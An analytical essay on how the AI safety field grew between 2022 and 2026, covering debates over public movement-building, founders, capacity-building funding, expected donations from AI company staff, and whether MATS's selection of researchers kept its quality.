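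Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published in late 2025, describes how AI safety became separated from universities. Academics had long avoided the field. Krueger said most of them considered it "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

Safety researchers also had practical reasons for staying outside academia. Training one of the most advanced models in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, which no university could afford. Even the fastest conferences took about three months to publish a paper, and Hobbhahn said that three months in this work was like three years elsewhere. Hiring a friend of a friend was also easier than vetting a stranger. Krueger had asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish at the main conferences.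 They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy.

By 2025 the academics' suspicion had faded. Saphra called safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years. MATS's acceptance rate was almost as low as Harvard's. The established programmes had room for so few of the people interested that universities were an obvious place for the rest.

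Transformer also argued that the field needed outsiders to check its work. In a small community whose members share funders, offices and friends, a few ideas can dominate without much scrutiny. Public trust in scientists rests partly on peer review and long training, which the field had largely given up for speed. This is a good reason to submit work to outside reviewers and take their objections seriously, but a weaker reason to enlarge the field, because a newcomer who moves into the same offices and depends on the same funders may soon share the same blind spots.

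### Ngo's two scenarios

In autumn 2023, during a debate about campaigning for a pause, the researcher Richard Ngo described two ways the AI safety community might develop. He disclosed that he worked at OpenAI.

In the first, the community comes to know more about cutting-edge AI than any other. The best young machine learning researchers join because it is the most interesting place to talk about the models, much as early computer enthusiasts created hacker culture. They run experiments constantly and absorb the main ideas about alignment as they go. When the public eventually demands regulation, many competent people are ready to staff the institutions that carry it out.

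In the second, the community comes to resemble the environmental movement. It reaches more people but drives away many of the most capable researchers. Ngo said someone had called a friend of his, a machine learning researcher, "worse than Hitler". Members exaggerate the dangers of current models to win support, and treat despair as proof that they are serious. They obstruct useful alignment research for fear that it will speed up AI or help companies look responsible, just as some environmentalists have blocked nuclear power. The laws they win are full of loopholes because the movement cares more about making a statement than about the details.

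Ngo admitted that he had exaggerated both. He thought public support for strong regulation could be valuable, and he was not asking people to stop campaigning for a pause. He wanted campaigners to consider how their methods would affect the community's culture and whether good researchers would still want to join it.

A reader argued that the two stories could just as easily have the opposite moral. The friendly community of experts might make progress too slowly, or speed up AI by drawing talented people into it. The movement might build broad coalitions, put AI on the agenda of national governments and attract vast sums for research, as environmentalists did for clean energy. Ngo agreed that climate campaigners had raised a lot of money for renewables, but he thought alignment would benefit less from the same approach because progress was harder to measure, money was less of a limit and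 the technology was changing faster.

Another reader rejected the choice, saying people could accept what activists got right without adopting the rest. A third said climate research suggested that radical protest drew more people to mainstream environmental views than it repelled. That would address a worry about public opinion, but Ngo was mainly worried about machine learning researchers, who might react differently.

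In a later talk, Ngo gave another reason for care. When the field was small and obscure, it made sense to try many ambitious projects in the hope of a few great successes, because failures did little damage. Once the field could influence national policy, it could also do harm on a national scale. He again used environmentalism as a warning, and credited it only with helping solar power. This account was one-sided, and he invited his audience to dispute it.

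### Leicht's case against building a movement

By 2025 some funders and training programmes were trying to create the public support that Ngo had been cautious about. That September, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that these efforts would probably do more harm than good.

He first considered who would join a large movement. Most people who want AI regulated are worried about jobs, the environment, inequality or the power of technology companies, rather than about losing control of superintelligent machines, and the movement would have to appeal to those worries. It would also need simple demands that stayed the same for years, whereas useful AI policy changes with the technology. If a movement had formed around a ban on models above the level of GPT-4, its central demand would have been unworkable by 2025.

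Leicht expected an AI safety movement to stick to outdated demands, or to drift towards causes that were more popular and easier to explain, because there is no visible measure of whether the risk of extinction is falling. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits without losing their supporters because everyone can see whether fewer people are dying.

He also thought a failed movement would damage support that already existed. In 2025, 99 American senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he believed public opposition had helped because it looked genuine. If safety groups had spent the previous year organising that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as bought by the groups' funders. Politicians treat a few thousand angry callers as a sign of what many other voters think, but stop if they learn that somebody recruited the callers.

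Research on other causes suggests that radical groups can help moderates if the public sees the two as clearly separate. Leicht doubted this would hold for AI safety, where protest groups and policy organisations might share funders. He recommended small groups, each with a specific constituency, such as young people, artists or workers, and a specific issue. He urged funders and training programmes to stay away from movement-building.

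One reader questioned Leicht's claim that changing demands would weaken a movement. The reader pointed out that much of the coalition behind Brexit had reassembled within a decade under the same leader, with new demands and the complaint that elites had thwarted the old ones. The reader added that this was hardly a recipe for good policy, so the example supports one half of Leicht's argument and undermines the other. John Sherman, a former television producer who campaigns about extinction risk, was angrier. He asked what gave a small group in San Francisco the right to decide who should hear about a danger to everyone's children. Leicht replied that he did not object to people taking part but opposed organisations manufacturing their participation as a strategy.

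This distinction is hard to draw in practice. Most lasting political movements have had paid organisers, and few people would call trade unions fake for that reason. Leicht's argument depends on politicians treating AI safety differently because its funding comes from a few rich donors whom its opponents already watch closely. The Senate vote shows that apparently spontaneous opposition can work, but it provides little evidence about whether organised opposition would have failed.

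### The case for a broader base

Supporters of a public movement thought quiet influence had already been tried and was not enough. Transformer lists the main successes of that approach as President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the British institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. President Trump then revoked the order, and the European Union moved to weaken and delay its law. In August 2025, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives launched with over $100 million to support candidates who favoured the industry. Donors to AI safety could not easily outspend the network, but enough voters might counter its influence. In an Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 72% of people in Britain said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier.

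Turning such opinions into action had proved difficult. Elmore said her group's protests were often tiny because people who really understood the issue "tend to not like protesting". In March 2026, a march on AI companies' offices in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published the following month.

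That article argues for starting with what people already fear. In a poll it cites, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its concerns about AI, below job losses, surveillance and children's safety. Sherman called worries about losing work or power to machines "side roads" that might lead people to worry about losing control of them. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First expected Congress to pass an AI law eventually, and thought its contents would reflect whichever organised groups had taken part.

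McCoy and Leicht disagreed mainly about what would happen if the field did nothing. Leicht thought general support for regulation was already strong enough to be useful. McCoy thought unorganised support would go to whoever organised it first, and that a law written to address other people's concerns would not cover extinction.

Campaigners can test how to open a conversation with the public about AI. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, measuring how willing they were to act on different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* recommends the trial to people in AI safety, whose messages to the public had mostly been about catastrophe.

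Early coalition politics confirmed some of Leicht's fears. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting data centre construction until Congress passed laws on AI safety, electricity prices and the sharing of AI's profits. In Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, Shakeel Hashim noted that Sanders spoke at length about extinction but Ocasio-Cortez did not, and described safety as a "very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. He nevertheless thought populism might be the only way to get existential risk considered at all, because politicians in power had shown so little interest in careful expert proposals.

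Violence made the question of association more urgent. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk and had reportedly posted in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack. A year earlier, the Center for AI Safety had hired Sherman to run public engagement and parted with him about two weeks later, after clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. He said he regretted his language.

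Leicht had warned that incidents like these would damage every organisation connected with safety. Transformer drew the opposite lesson, arguing that political organising gives frightened people something useful to do. It noted that decades of climate campaigning had not led to the violence one might expect from so frightening a message. A single attack cannot show which explanation is right, because it happened when a movement existed but was still very small.

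Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thought confrontational groups could help or harm a cause. The British group Insulate Britain blocked major roads and made itself unpopular, but it drew much more attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won changes in policy. She thought the climate movement could contain such different groups because they shared the goal of limiting warming. She was unsure whether people worried about AI for reasons as different as extinction, copyright and data centres could ever agree on a shared goal.

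### Choosing between scientists and supporters

Some campaigners without a mass following tried to influence governments. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) described how the campaign group ControlAI emailed British politicians and explained the danger of extinction to them directly. In little more than a year, it briefed over 150 lawmakers, and 112 supported its call for binding regulation, though this was still far from a law. The group also advertised to the public, but these politicians gave their support without pressure from a large movement.

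In Ngo's first scenario, the field needs many more scientists but has little need for a mass movement. He told McLean that the field was too eager for money and influence, and that it should earn legitimacy by being open and informing the public clearly. Someone can therefore want the public to know much more about AI risk without wanting to recruit them into a movement. Leicht also has good reason to welcome mainstream researchers, since he thought the field's two main assets were expert credibility and public support that nobody had manufactured.

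The reverse position makes sense for people who doubt that technical work will succeed in time. Elmore told McLean that people in AI safety had convinced themselves that the best way to save the world was the technical work they happened to enjoy. If she is right, adding a thousand interpretability researchers would achieve little, but getting that many more people to write to their representatives might help slow AI down.

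MIRI's priorities shifted a long way after it cut back its public outreach in 2013. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. In early 2026 they met Sanders at MIRI's offices, and Soares spoke at the San Francisco protest.

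## The case that the field has grown too slowly, 2025 to 2026

Two months after MIRI's book for the public came out, Ryan Kidd of MATS criticised the field's caution about starting organisations and letting them grow. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he argued that funders had held back young organisations and that a general feeling that fast growth was risky had discouraged people from founding new ones. He added that the leading AI companies had grown two to three times larger every year since the 2022 memo against mass movement building, "apparently unconcerned by dilution".

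Kidd accepted that slowing a particular organisation could be right. He worried more about the effect on everyone else, because founders who expect funders to limit their growth have less reason to try anything ambitious. He didn't say whether the companies had grown that fast in staff, revenue or something else. If he meant staff, a company that doubled every year for three years would be 8 times larger, and one that tripled would be 27 times larger. By McAleese's estimates, the AI safety field grew less than threefold between 2022 and 2025.

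Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the companies' growth had been bad for the world, and that it was a mistake to think of AI safety as racing against them. Kidd agreed that their growth was bad, but thought it would be worse if safety researchers failed to keep up. He wanted to minimize the extra effort of making each new system safe, which takes more researchers as the systems multiply. Habryka doubted that the safety work done inside companies had achieved much. He thought Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, was about as well aligned as anything Anthropic was making. If he is right about that, matching the companies' growth would gain the field very little.

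### Growing ten or a hundred times in eight years

Kidd suggested making the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would require growth of about 33% to 78% a year. He reported that the number of researchers placed in safety work was growing by only 25% a year. At that rate, it would grow about sixfold in eight years. The table applies these rates, and the range from McAleese's data, to a field of 1,100 people.

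| Yearly growth | Where the rate comes from | Growth over eight years | People after eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | Low estimate for 2022–2025 | 3.5 times | 3,900 |
| 25% | Kidd's figure for researchers placed | 6 times | 6,600 |
| 33% | Kidd's lower target | 10 times | 11,000 |
| 40% | High estimate for 2022–2025 | 15 times | 16,000 |
| 78% | Kidd's upper target | 100 times | 110,000 |

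The lower target requires growth close to the field's existing rate. If that rate was nearer 40% than 17%, the field would grow tenfold without speeding up. The upper target would make the field slightly larger than the 100,000 machine learning and AI researchers that *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* counted in 2023. The field would have to double about every 14 months to reach it. Existing programmes might manage tenfold growth by becoming somewhat bigger and better, but hundredfold growth would mean recruiting whole professions. Kidd didn't explain how to choose between the two targets.

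### Where the bottleneck lies

Kidd also reported that applications to take part in MATS were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, and applications to be a mentor by a factor of 2.2. Because the number of researchers placed was growing by a factor of 1.25, the number of applicants for each one was rising by 44% a year (1.8 / 1.25 = 1.44), enough to triple in three years. Mentors had been scarce during the funding boom, but by 2025 the number of would-be mentors was growing faster than the number of would-be students. MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022 and 27% of those who applied for winter 2026.

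Kidd concluded that the main constraints were training programmes and founders. His figures are good evidence that the field was not short of interested people, but weaker evidence about what was holding them back, because an applicant needs a place on a programme and then a job, and has to be good enough for both. The number of suitable people may also have grown more slowly than the number of applications, if each applicant was applying to more programmes or applicants were weaker on average. Kidd and Habryka disagreed sharply about whether the quality of MATS participants had risen or fallen.

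Later evidence suggests that hiring limited the field's growth more than training did. Kairos and Constellation expected fellowships to train about 2,000 researchers in 2026. Even if the field already had 3,000 people, growth of 25% would create only 750 new posts that year, plus vacancies left by people who moved on. Training places are also fairly easy to add. SPAR, a research programme that Kairos runs, accepted about 300 people in one round, roughly three times as many as MATS. Kidd said this was easier because SPAR is remote, lets people take part in their spare time and pays no stipends.

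An organisation that can employ and supervise 50 researchers is much harder to create, so the shortage of jobs supports Kidd's emphasis on founders more than it supports enlarging programmes like his own. Habryka pointed out that anyone who only wanted a bigger field could send people to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which could hire plenty of them, but he thought the consequences would be bad. For people who agree with him about the companies, the field is short of good places to work outside them.

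### Why there were so few founders

Kidd thought the field's culture put people off founding organisations. Effective altruism and the online movement around LessWrong were mostly started by academics and by technology workers who didn't manage others, and both movements admired original thinking more than the ability to organise people. The people most alert to catastrophe also tend to be sceptical and risk-averse, so they are unlikely to start companies. Researchers had higher status than founders, often better pay, and easier access to influential advisers. Even the field's successful founders mostly ran research groups and did research themselves.

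He wanted funders to invite proposals specifically for new organisations, and career advisers to treat founding one as a standard career path. He also recommended incubators, which give new founders advice, contacts and sometimes money. He said about 10% of former MATS participants had founded something, although he had done little to encourage them beyond a short talk in each programme and an offer to chat. He suspected most of them had already wanted to found something, so the figure doesn't show how many more founders encouragement would produce.

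Kidd disagreed with the objection that the field lacked good ideas for all these people to work on. He listed research areas that he thought could take many more people, including AI control, governance and interpretability. If ideas were scarce, he thought the field should run contests, fund unusual research programmes and reach more outsiders, since most clever people had never worked on AI safety. This is a reasonable answer if outsiders can recognise the important problems, but it will be less convincing to people who think the field's own members mostly fail to do so.

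Readers differed about the status problem. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thought founding an organisation was already prestigious, at least once it seemed to be going well. A leader of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, thought many people in AI safety undervalued work that multiplies the efforts of others, and that the training programme MATS therefore had less prestige and found hiring harder than he would have liked. Both could be right, since the founder of a respected laboratory and an operations manager at a programme like MATS are in very different positions.

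### Bergal's case for moving people into capacity-building

By March 2026 Kidd had support from Asya Bergal, who worked at the field's largest funder. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, she argued that many of the people safety organisations were then hiring for technical or policy work would do more good by starting a field-building organisation or joining one early. Her examples of employers included Apollo Research, METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams. She was referring to marginal hires, the last people an organisation takes on, whose absence would affect it least.

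Bergal had faced a similar choice. When she joined Open Philanthropy in 2021, she split her time between technical and capacity-building grants. She later moved entirely to capacity-building because she thought that team was achieving several times as much, perhaps ten times. By 2026 she thought the opportunities in technical research had improved considerably, so the gap was probably smaller. She still found people in the field much less eager to do capacity-building work than her team was to fund it.

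Her multiplier argument is that recruiting one equally talented friend nearly doubles a person's lifetime contribution. This depends on how good the recruiter's own research or policy work would have been, how easily the recruiter can persuade people of similar talent, and what the friend would have done otherwise.

Catherine Brewer, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, guessed in her interview with Bergal that she took AI safety seriously about six months sooner because people around her at Oxford were already thinking about it. If a recruiter spends a month getting someone to enter the field six months sooner, the field gains six months of work for one month of recruiting, which is a good return but far less than a whole career. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 formula treats the growth of a whole movement in the same way, based on how much sooner it happens.

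Bergal offered evidence mainly for the premise about persuasion. For the premise comparing capacity-building with direct work, she said she had no rigorous method and was relying on intuition. She asked several people outside her team for their opinions. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed that the field did too little capacity-building, but emphasised that researchers should do more of it alongside their research. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, didn't know how many of the new hires Bergal had in mind could found an organisation, but thought those who could should seriously consider it. He also thought that later events had discredited any rule of thumb that would have told people not to work on MATS in its early days.

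Bergal and Kidd both worked in the kind of organisation they wanted people to value more. Kidd declared this as a conflict of interest and described his post as a lot of "hot takes" with less support than he would have liked. Bergal listed MATS among her team's biggest grantees, and she published the career stories of Kidd and eight others, two of whom worked at Coefficient Giving. Kidd and Bergal had seen more newcomers enter the field than almost anyone else, so their opinions are well informed but not independent of each other.

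### What a survey of people who stayed can show

Bergal's main evidence was the 2023 survey in which 60% of 329 respondents named a programme or organisation that her team funded among their top four influences. Her team had run a similar survey in 2020, but the results in her post are from 2023.

Even allowing for the biases Bergal acknowledged, the survey is decent evidence that recruiting programmes mattered to many people who ended up in the field. If careers depended on so many accidents that deliberate recruiting could hardly affect them, far fewer than 60% of respondents would have thought of a recruiting programme without prompting.

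A survey of people who stayed in the field can't show how often a programme succeeds, because it leaves out most of the people for whom the programme failed. Suppose two courses each produce 20 people who work in AI safety and credit the course. One taught 40 students, while the other taught 2,000, bored most of them and sent 30 into capabilities research. Both would get the same score. Finding out which was better would require following everyone who enrolled, and ideally comparing them with similar applicants who narrowly missed a place.

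The survey also doesn't account for cost. Aric Floyd, who presents 80,000 Hours' videos about AI, told Bergal that a 2022 workshop called Icecone had persuaded him to do something about AI risk with his life. He also called the resources spent on each attendee "kind of absurd". The spending impressed him because he took it as a sign that the organisers were serious. A cheaper event might therefore have affected him less, but it might also have reached many more people.

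The survey also provides little evidence about some of the programmes her team was funding most heavily by 2026. Only 6 of the 329 respondents named MATS, which was about two years old at the time, and 5 named the online course in AI safety that BlueDot took over, while 37 named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. The survey supports the general claim that organised efforts can change careers, but anyone deciding whether to double the size of MATS needs newer evidence about that programme.

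A lesson Bergal drew from her team's experience helps explain why she wanted more founders. A few books, blogs and videos have enormous influence but most have little, so she would not expect an average writer to recruit many people. A retreat or course can change careers without being exceptionally good, often because newcomers meet someone who already does the work. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, went to the San Francisco Bay Area for a workshop and expected to stay three days. Someone he met at the workshop offered him a job as a teaching assistant, so he stayed for six weeks, and the job led to an internship.

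### Recruits who drift towards easier problems

A commenter on Kidd's post doubted that multipliers usually work, arguing that recruiters struggle to get people to work on the right problem because newcomers tend to drift towards easier but useless ones. The commenter thought this had happened at MATS, which they said had dropped nearly all its mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two mentors, whose work he considered important, and that MATS had consulted a committee of experts and feedback from earlier participants. The commenter then conceded that the criticism had been cruel and offered little argument, and called MATS the best-run organisation they had come across. They still thought that Kidd should judge research priorities better than the field as a whole.

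Drift can cancel a multiplier. If recruits do work worth a tenth as much as the recruiter's own would have been, the recruiter has to bring in ten people to break even. A MATS mentor said drift happens partly because three months is too short for deep scientific work, and participants' careers benefit most from projects with easily recognisable results, even if their mentor would rather they spent the time thinking. For his latest round, he chose people who seemed happy to think without producing anything obvious. A funder could encourage this with longer grants, but it would then have less evidence when deciding whom to fund again.

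The remaining disagreement is about which research is useful, and counting recruits can't resolve it. People who expect ordinary experimental work on current models to help a great deal will see most MATS projects as successes, while those who think only the hard theoretical problems matter will see most of them as a move away from those problems.

### Founders without research judgement

Nanda wanted more good founders but didn't want to encourage inexperienced people to start organisations. A new researcher usually has a mentor, whereas the head of an organisation must constantly decide what is worth doing and may never find out that a decision was wrong. He struggled to think of a successful safety organisation that had started without a highly experienced co-founder, and he expected most attempts to start interpretability organisations to fail.

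Kidd agreed that strong researchers should lead research organisations, but not that everyone else needed the same background. He thought founders of training programmes, campaigns and software products might learn mostly by doing. He reminded Nanda that MATS had first asked Nanda to be a mentor when he had little mentoring experience and relatively few papers, and that he had since become one of the field's most effective mentors. The example shows that taking a chance on an unproven person can work, but Nanda already knew a lot about AI safety by then, so it is a weak argument for founders who don't.

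Habryka argued that judgement matters more in AI safety than in business, because a company that makes something useless eventually runs out of customers, while a charity can continue for as long as its donors like it. He expected that young people told to start something "in AI safety" would end up selling training tasks to AI companies, which would make the models more capable and probably leave the world worse off. Kidd knew of only two such businesses from the field, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety. Habryka replied that selling training tasks had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such businesses would appear within a year or two.

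Someone who invests in a hundred start-ups can lose only the money invested, so one great success pays for many failures. Another reader argued that an AI safety organisation, by contrast, could do unlimited damage as well as unlimited good, so its founders should be averse to risk. Kidd thought significant harm was hard to do, because so many people were already working to make AI more powerful that one misguided start-up would add little. He made exceptions for a new company building the most advanced systems and for a toxic campaign group.

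Even competent founders may choose the wrong thing to build. One commenter thought the best reason to found an organisation was to work on a problem others had neglected, and that incubators and investors would steer founders towards whatever was already popular. Kidd saw nothing wrong with founders copying existing organisations. He said there were only three or four safety testing organisations of reasonable size, and they had a great many risks and new models to examine. Copying something that works helps if the aim is to employ more people quickly, but it doesn't address important problems the field has overlooked.

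### Dependence on one funder and the AI companies

For supporters of rapid growth, the most worrying objection was a commenter's question about who would pay for it. In practice, only Open Philanthropy could fund what the commenter called an army of researchers, so anyone building one would have to do work that Open Philanthropy liked. The commenter thought that Open Philanthropy's outlook was close to Anthropic's and that, until recently, its senior staff had often recommended jobs at AI companies. Those companies also had most of the field's prestige. Founders who depended on the funder's approval and wanted their students to get good jobs would end up doing what AI developers wanted without being told to. A sceptic might even say that MATS was spending scarce charitable money to train staff for some of the world's richest companies.

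Kidd took this seriously. MATS chose some mentors for their unusual views and put people who disagreed on its selection committee, whose members had to declare conflicts of interest. He expected the field to become less narrow as it grew. That would happen if growth brought in new donors and employers. More money from the same funder to the same kinds of organisation would enlarge the field without making it more independent.

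A reply to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argued more broadly that capacity-building may have done far more harm than good if Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic count among its results. All three companies, it said, existed partly because of efforts to spread concern about AI risk. Bergal answered that anyone who blames capacity-building for the companies must also credit it with the whole movement to prevent catastrophe. She thought that without either, the world would have faced much the same dangers a little later and with less understanding of them. She also expected recruiting to speed up AI much less in future, because so many other people and so much money had since come into AI.

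Habryka thought it plausible, but not obvious, that the overall effect had been negative. He wanted to distinguish capacity-building that sends people where they have an incentive to build more powerful AI from capacity-building that helps them explain to others what is happening. A fellowship that supplies staff to AI companies and a public education project could therefore have opposite effects, even if a funder counts both as "field-building".

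In the same discussion, someone at MATS put its ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs at 8 to 1, well below the 40 to 1 in Kidd's 2025 estimates, perhaps because the lower figure included capabilities work outside the leading AI companies. The same person now thought one typical new safety researcher could make up for as many as 100 typical capabilities researchers, compared with 5 to 10 in Kidd's 2023 estimate. At 8 to 1, MATS would still do more good than harm unless each person in capabilities did at least eight times as much harm as each person in safety did good.

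Other readers of Bergal's post worried about the people she hoped to recruit. One had met dozens of people who felt pressure to move into AI regardless of their skills, including some with long experience of other charitable work. Another thought able people avoided field-building because it didn't seem like a real career, and proposed that a funder pay founders $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if their project collapsed and they couldn't find another decent job. This would cost at most $300,000 a person, and the reader expected most founders to find work within months. The guarantee would be cheap next to the $150 million Bergal's team gave away in a year, provided it persuaded people who would otherwise not have moved into field-building.

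### Whether the past decade should have gone differently

In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who selects posts for the EA Forum, brought Ord's 2014 essay back to readers' attention with a poll. He asked how far they agreed that effective altruists should have put more into community growth over the past decade "at the expense of research". Ord had recommended roughly that in the essay, so readers were partly judging whether the movement should have followed his advice more closely.

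Only three voters left comments, too few to show which way opinion leaned. One thought the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and that it had repeatedly taken people and money away from projects that were helping it grow. This voter was hesitant to be very confident because the decade had been a marked success. Another cited the School for Moral Ambition as a model of growth worth funding, saying it had got Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over highly paid ones. The third said their answer depended on their view that people who expected powerful AI soon had too much influence on the discussion.

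The poll concerned effective altruism as a whole, and voters had to weigh growth against research. Greenblatt thought the two supported each other in AI safety, because researchers make good recruiters and their results give newcomers something to join. Cotton-Barratt held the same view in 2015. If they are right, moving many people out of research to grow the field could make it less attractive to the people it most needs.

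### Preparing for money from AI company employees

The prospect of large donations gave supporters of growth a newer reason to hurry. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), Jeff Kaufman, who usually gives away half his income, considered dipping into his savings to give more that year. Many Anthropic employees had views close to effective altruism, and the company was reportedly considering going public at a valuation of about $300 billion. Kaufman thought a public offering could add billions of dollars in donations, so money given before then would probably do much more good.

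He was asking when to donate, but a reply to Bergal's post applied the idea to recruiting. It argued that once money is plentiful, the field will be short of good people and projects to fund. Capacity-building produces both but takes time to set up, and programmes like MATS can grow by building on their own results. The field should therefore expand before the donations arrive.

In January, Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* that the company's founders had pledged to donate most of their fortunes. Nan Ransohoff's lower forecast was that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation would give $37 billion a year to all causes. If 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.9 billion a year. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. At that rate, distributing $1.9 billion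 a year would take about 60 grantmakers, nearly twice as many as Coefficient Giving had working on AI in early 2026.

At $200,000 a year per person, the same $1.9 billion would employ more than 9,000 people. A field of 1,100 growing by 25% a year would take about ten years to add that many. Donors could partly avoid this problem by making larger grants, or by paying for computing power and advertising, which need fewer staff. They may also prefer other causes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the founders' pledge as a response to inequality.

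New donors could reduce the field's dependence on a single funder, but many may ask the same people for advice. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient Giving had begun advising other donors and was inviting enquiries from people who wanted to give more than $250,000 a year. It had already raised over $300 million from others for global health and wellbeing. Longview Philanthropy, another adviser, was well placed to help donors interested in AI safety. If most of the money goes through a few such organisations, founders will still have to satisfy the same small group of grantmakers. Donors on Anthropic's staff may also view the company favourably, which would make the commenter's worry about AI companies more serious.

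The field had prepared for a billion dollars a year once before, but FTX collapsed nine months after its Future Fund opened. The new forecasts depend on share prices and on how thousands of employees decide to use their wealth. An organisation that hires 100 people in anticipation may have to lay them off if the donations arrive late or go elsewhere. Training a few dozen grantmakers and founders in advance is less risky, because there were already too few of both for the money available in 2026.

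## Does fast growth lower the quality of new researchers?

The 2022 memo argued that the average researcher gets worse if the field recruits too many people. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that he didn't "really understand this concern". He thought that if outreach brought in many weak candidates, funders and programmes such as MATS could keep their standards high. Forums could moderate more strictly, and as a last resort grantmakers could slow the field down again by giving less.

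He added that growth might not lower the average, since most clever people had never worked on AI safety. Even if it did, he expected a larger field to achieve more. A field that doubles in size while output per researcher falls by a fifth still produces 60% more. This assumes that weak researchers don't get in the way of strong ones, but several people who replied to the post thought they would.

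### How applicants learn to look right

Habryka doubted that programmes could filter people as easily as Kidd supposed. People the field rejects may believe they deserve a share of its money and jobs, so they look for ways past the filter. They learn what impresses selectors, and every sign of talent becomes less reliable as more people imitate it. In the worst case, he expected capable groups to try to worsen the field's judgement so that they could get in. He saw something similar at elite universities, where he thought people who would not have got in decades ago now press for easier admission and higher grades.

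He compared the result to a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. Buyers will pay only an average price, so the owners of good cars stop selling. In the same way, a careful researcher gains little from an honest application if selectors can't tell it from a polished imitation.

When AI safety offered little money and some ridicule, few people had a reason to fake an interest in it. By 2025, jobs at AI companies were among the best paid and most prestigious in the world, and a training programme could lead to one. If Habryka is right, choosing researchers gets harder as the field succeeds, even if the people choosing them are as careful as before.

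Kidd had noticed little of this. He said that MATS had raised its admissions standard with every programme for four years and that rejected applicants put little pressure on him to lower it, though he said this might change. But he would notice complaints much more easily than imitation, because a successful imitator looks like a good applicant.

Another field-builder agreed that screening would get harder but thought the field might have to accept this to become large enough. The field-builder argued that investment banks, consultancies and trading firms also attract many ambitious applicants and seem to screen them well enough, but conceded that AI safety has worse feedback. A trading firm can see whether a recruit makes money, whereas a safety organisation may not know for years whether someone's work was useful.

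### What a falling acceptance rate can show

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 rate was about 7% among applicants who completed every stage. The acceptance rate for mentors also fell, from 100% to 27%.

Kidd gave these figures after Habryka said that participants were getting worse. Habryka replied that his theory predicted a falling acceptance rate, because a falling rate means more people are trying to get past the selectors. A rising rate would have counted against his theory. Kidd agreed with another reader that the figures alone didn't show that quality had held up.

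A simple calculation shows why they can't. Suppose selectors' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with how good a researcher each applicant would be, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than chance. If quality follows a bell curve, the top 33% by score will on average be 0.55 standard deviations better than the average applicant, and the top 4.3% will be 1.06 better. The stricter cut nearly doubles the advantage, as Kidd would expect. But if imitation weakens the correlation to 0.26, the top 4.3% will be only 0.55 better, the same as when MATS took a third of applicants. The gain would also disappear if the average applicant's quality fell by half a standard deviation.

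MATS (2026), an analysis of several cohorts dated 10 May, provides some evidence about the correlation. It is unsigned, appeared on a site other than MATS's own and reads like an internal document, so its figures should be treated with some caution. In the three cohorts from winter 2024–25 to winter 2025–26, information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of participants, equivalent to correlations of about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. The correlations don't fall steadily, as they might if imitation were spreading, but each is based on fewer than 60 people. They also exclude everyone MATS rejected, so they probably understate how well applications separate strong candidates from weak ones.

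Kidd also cited rising scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, as a sign that participants were improving. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, part of the same analysis, compared these scores with admissions and with mentors' ratings. A randomly chosen accepted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. Among those accepted, however, the correlation between test scores and mentors' overall ratings was −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in the three cohorts. This correlation would be expected to be low partly because few people with poor scores got in. Even so, better test scores are weak evidence of better researchers, and the analysis recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

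### Different ideas of a good researcher

Kidd claimed that MATS had raised its bar with every programme. This astonished Habryka, who thought the median participant had obviously become worse over the last few cohorts. He said that by the end of a programme half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival, and that they lost interest when he talked about strategy. He acknowledged they might be better machine learning researchers. Kidd replied that measures of participants' technical ability had "consistently increased".

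Kidd and Habryka partly agreed. Kidd said MATS mostly trained "iterators", people who are good at running and refining experiments. The share of "connectors", who link theory to experiments, seemed to have fallen, though he thought their number had generally grown with the programme. Habryka suggested that ratings had gone up because more mentors wanted only machine learning skill. Kidd called this basically correct and said he saw it as a strength.

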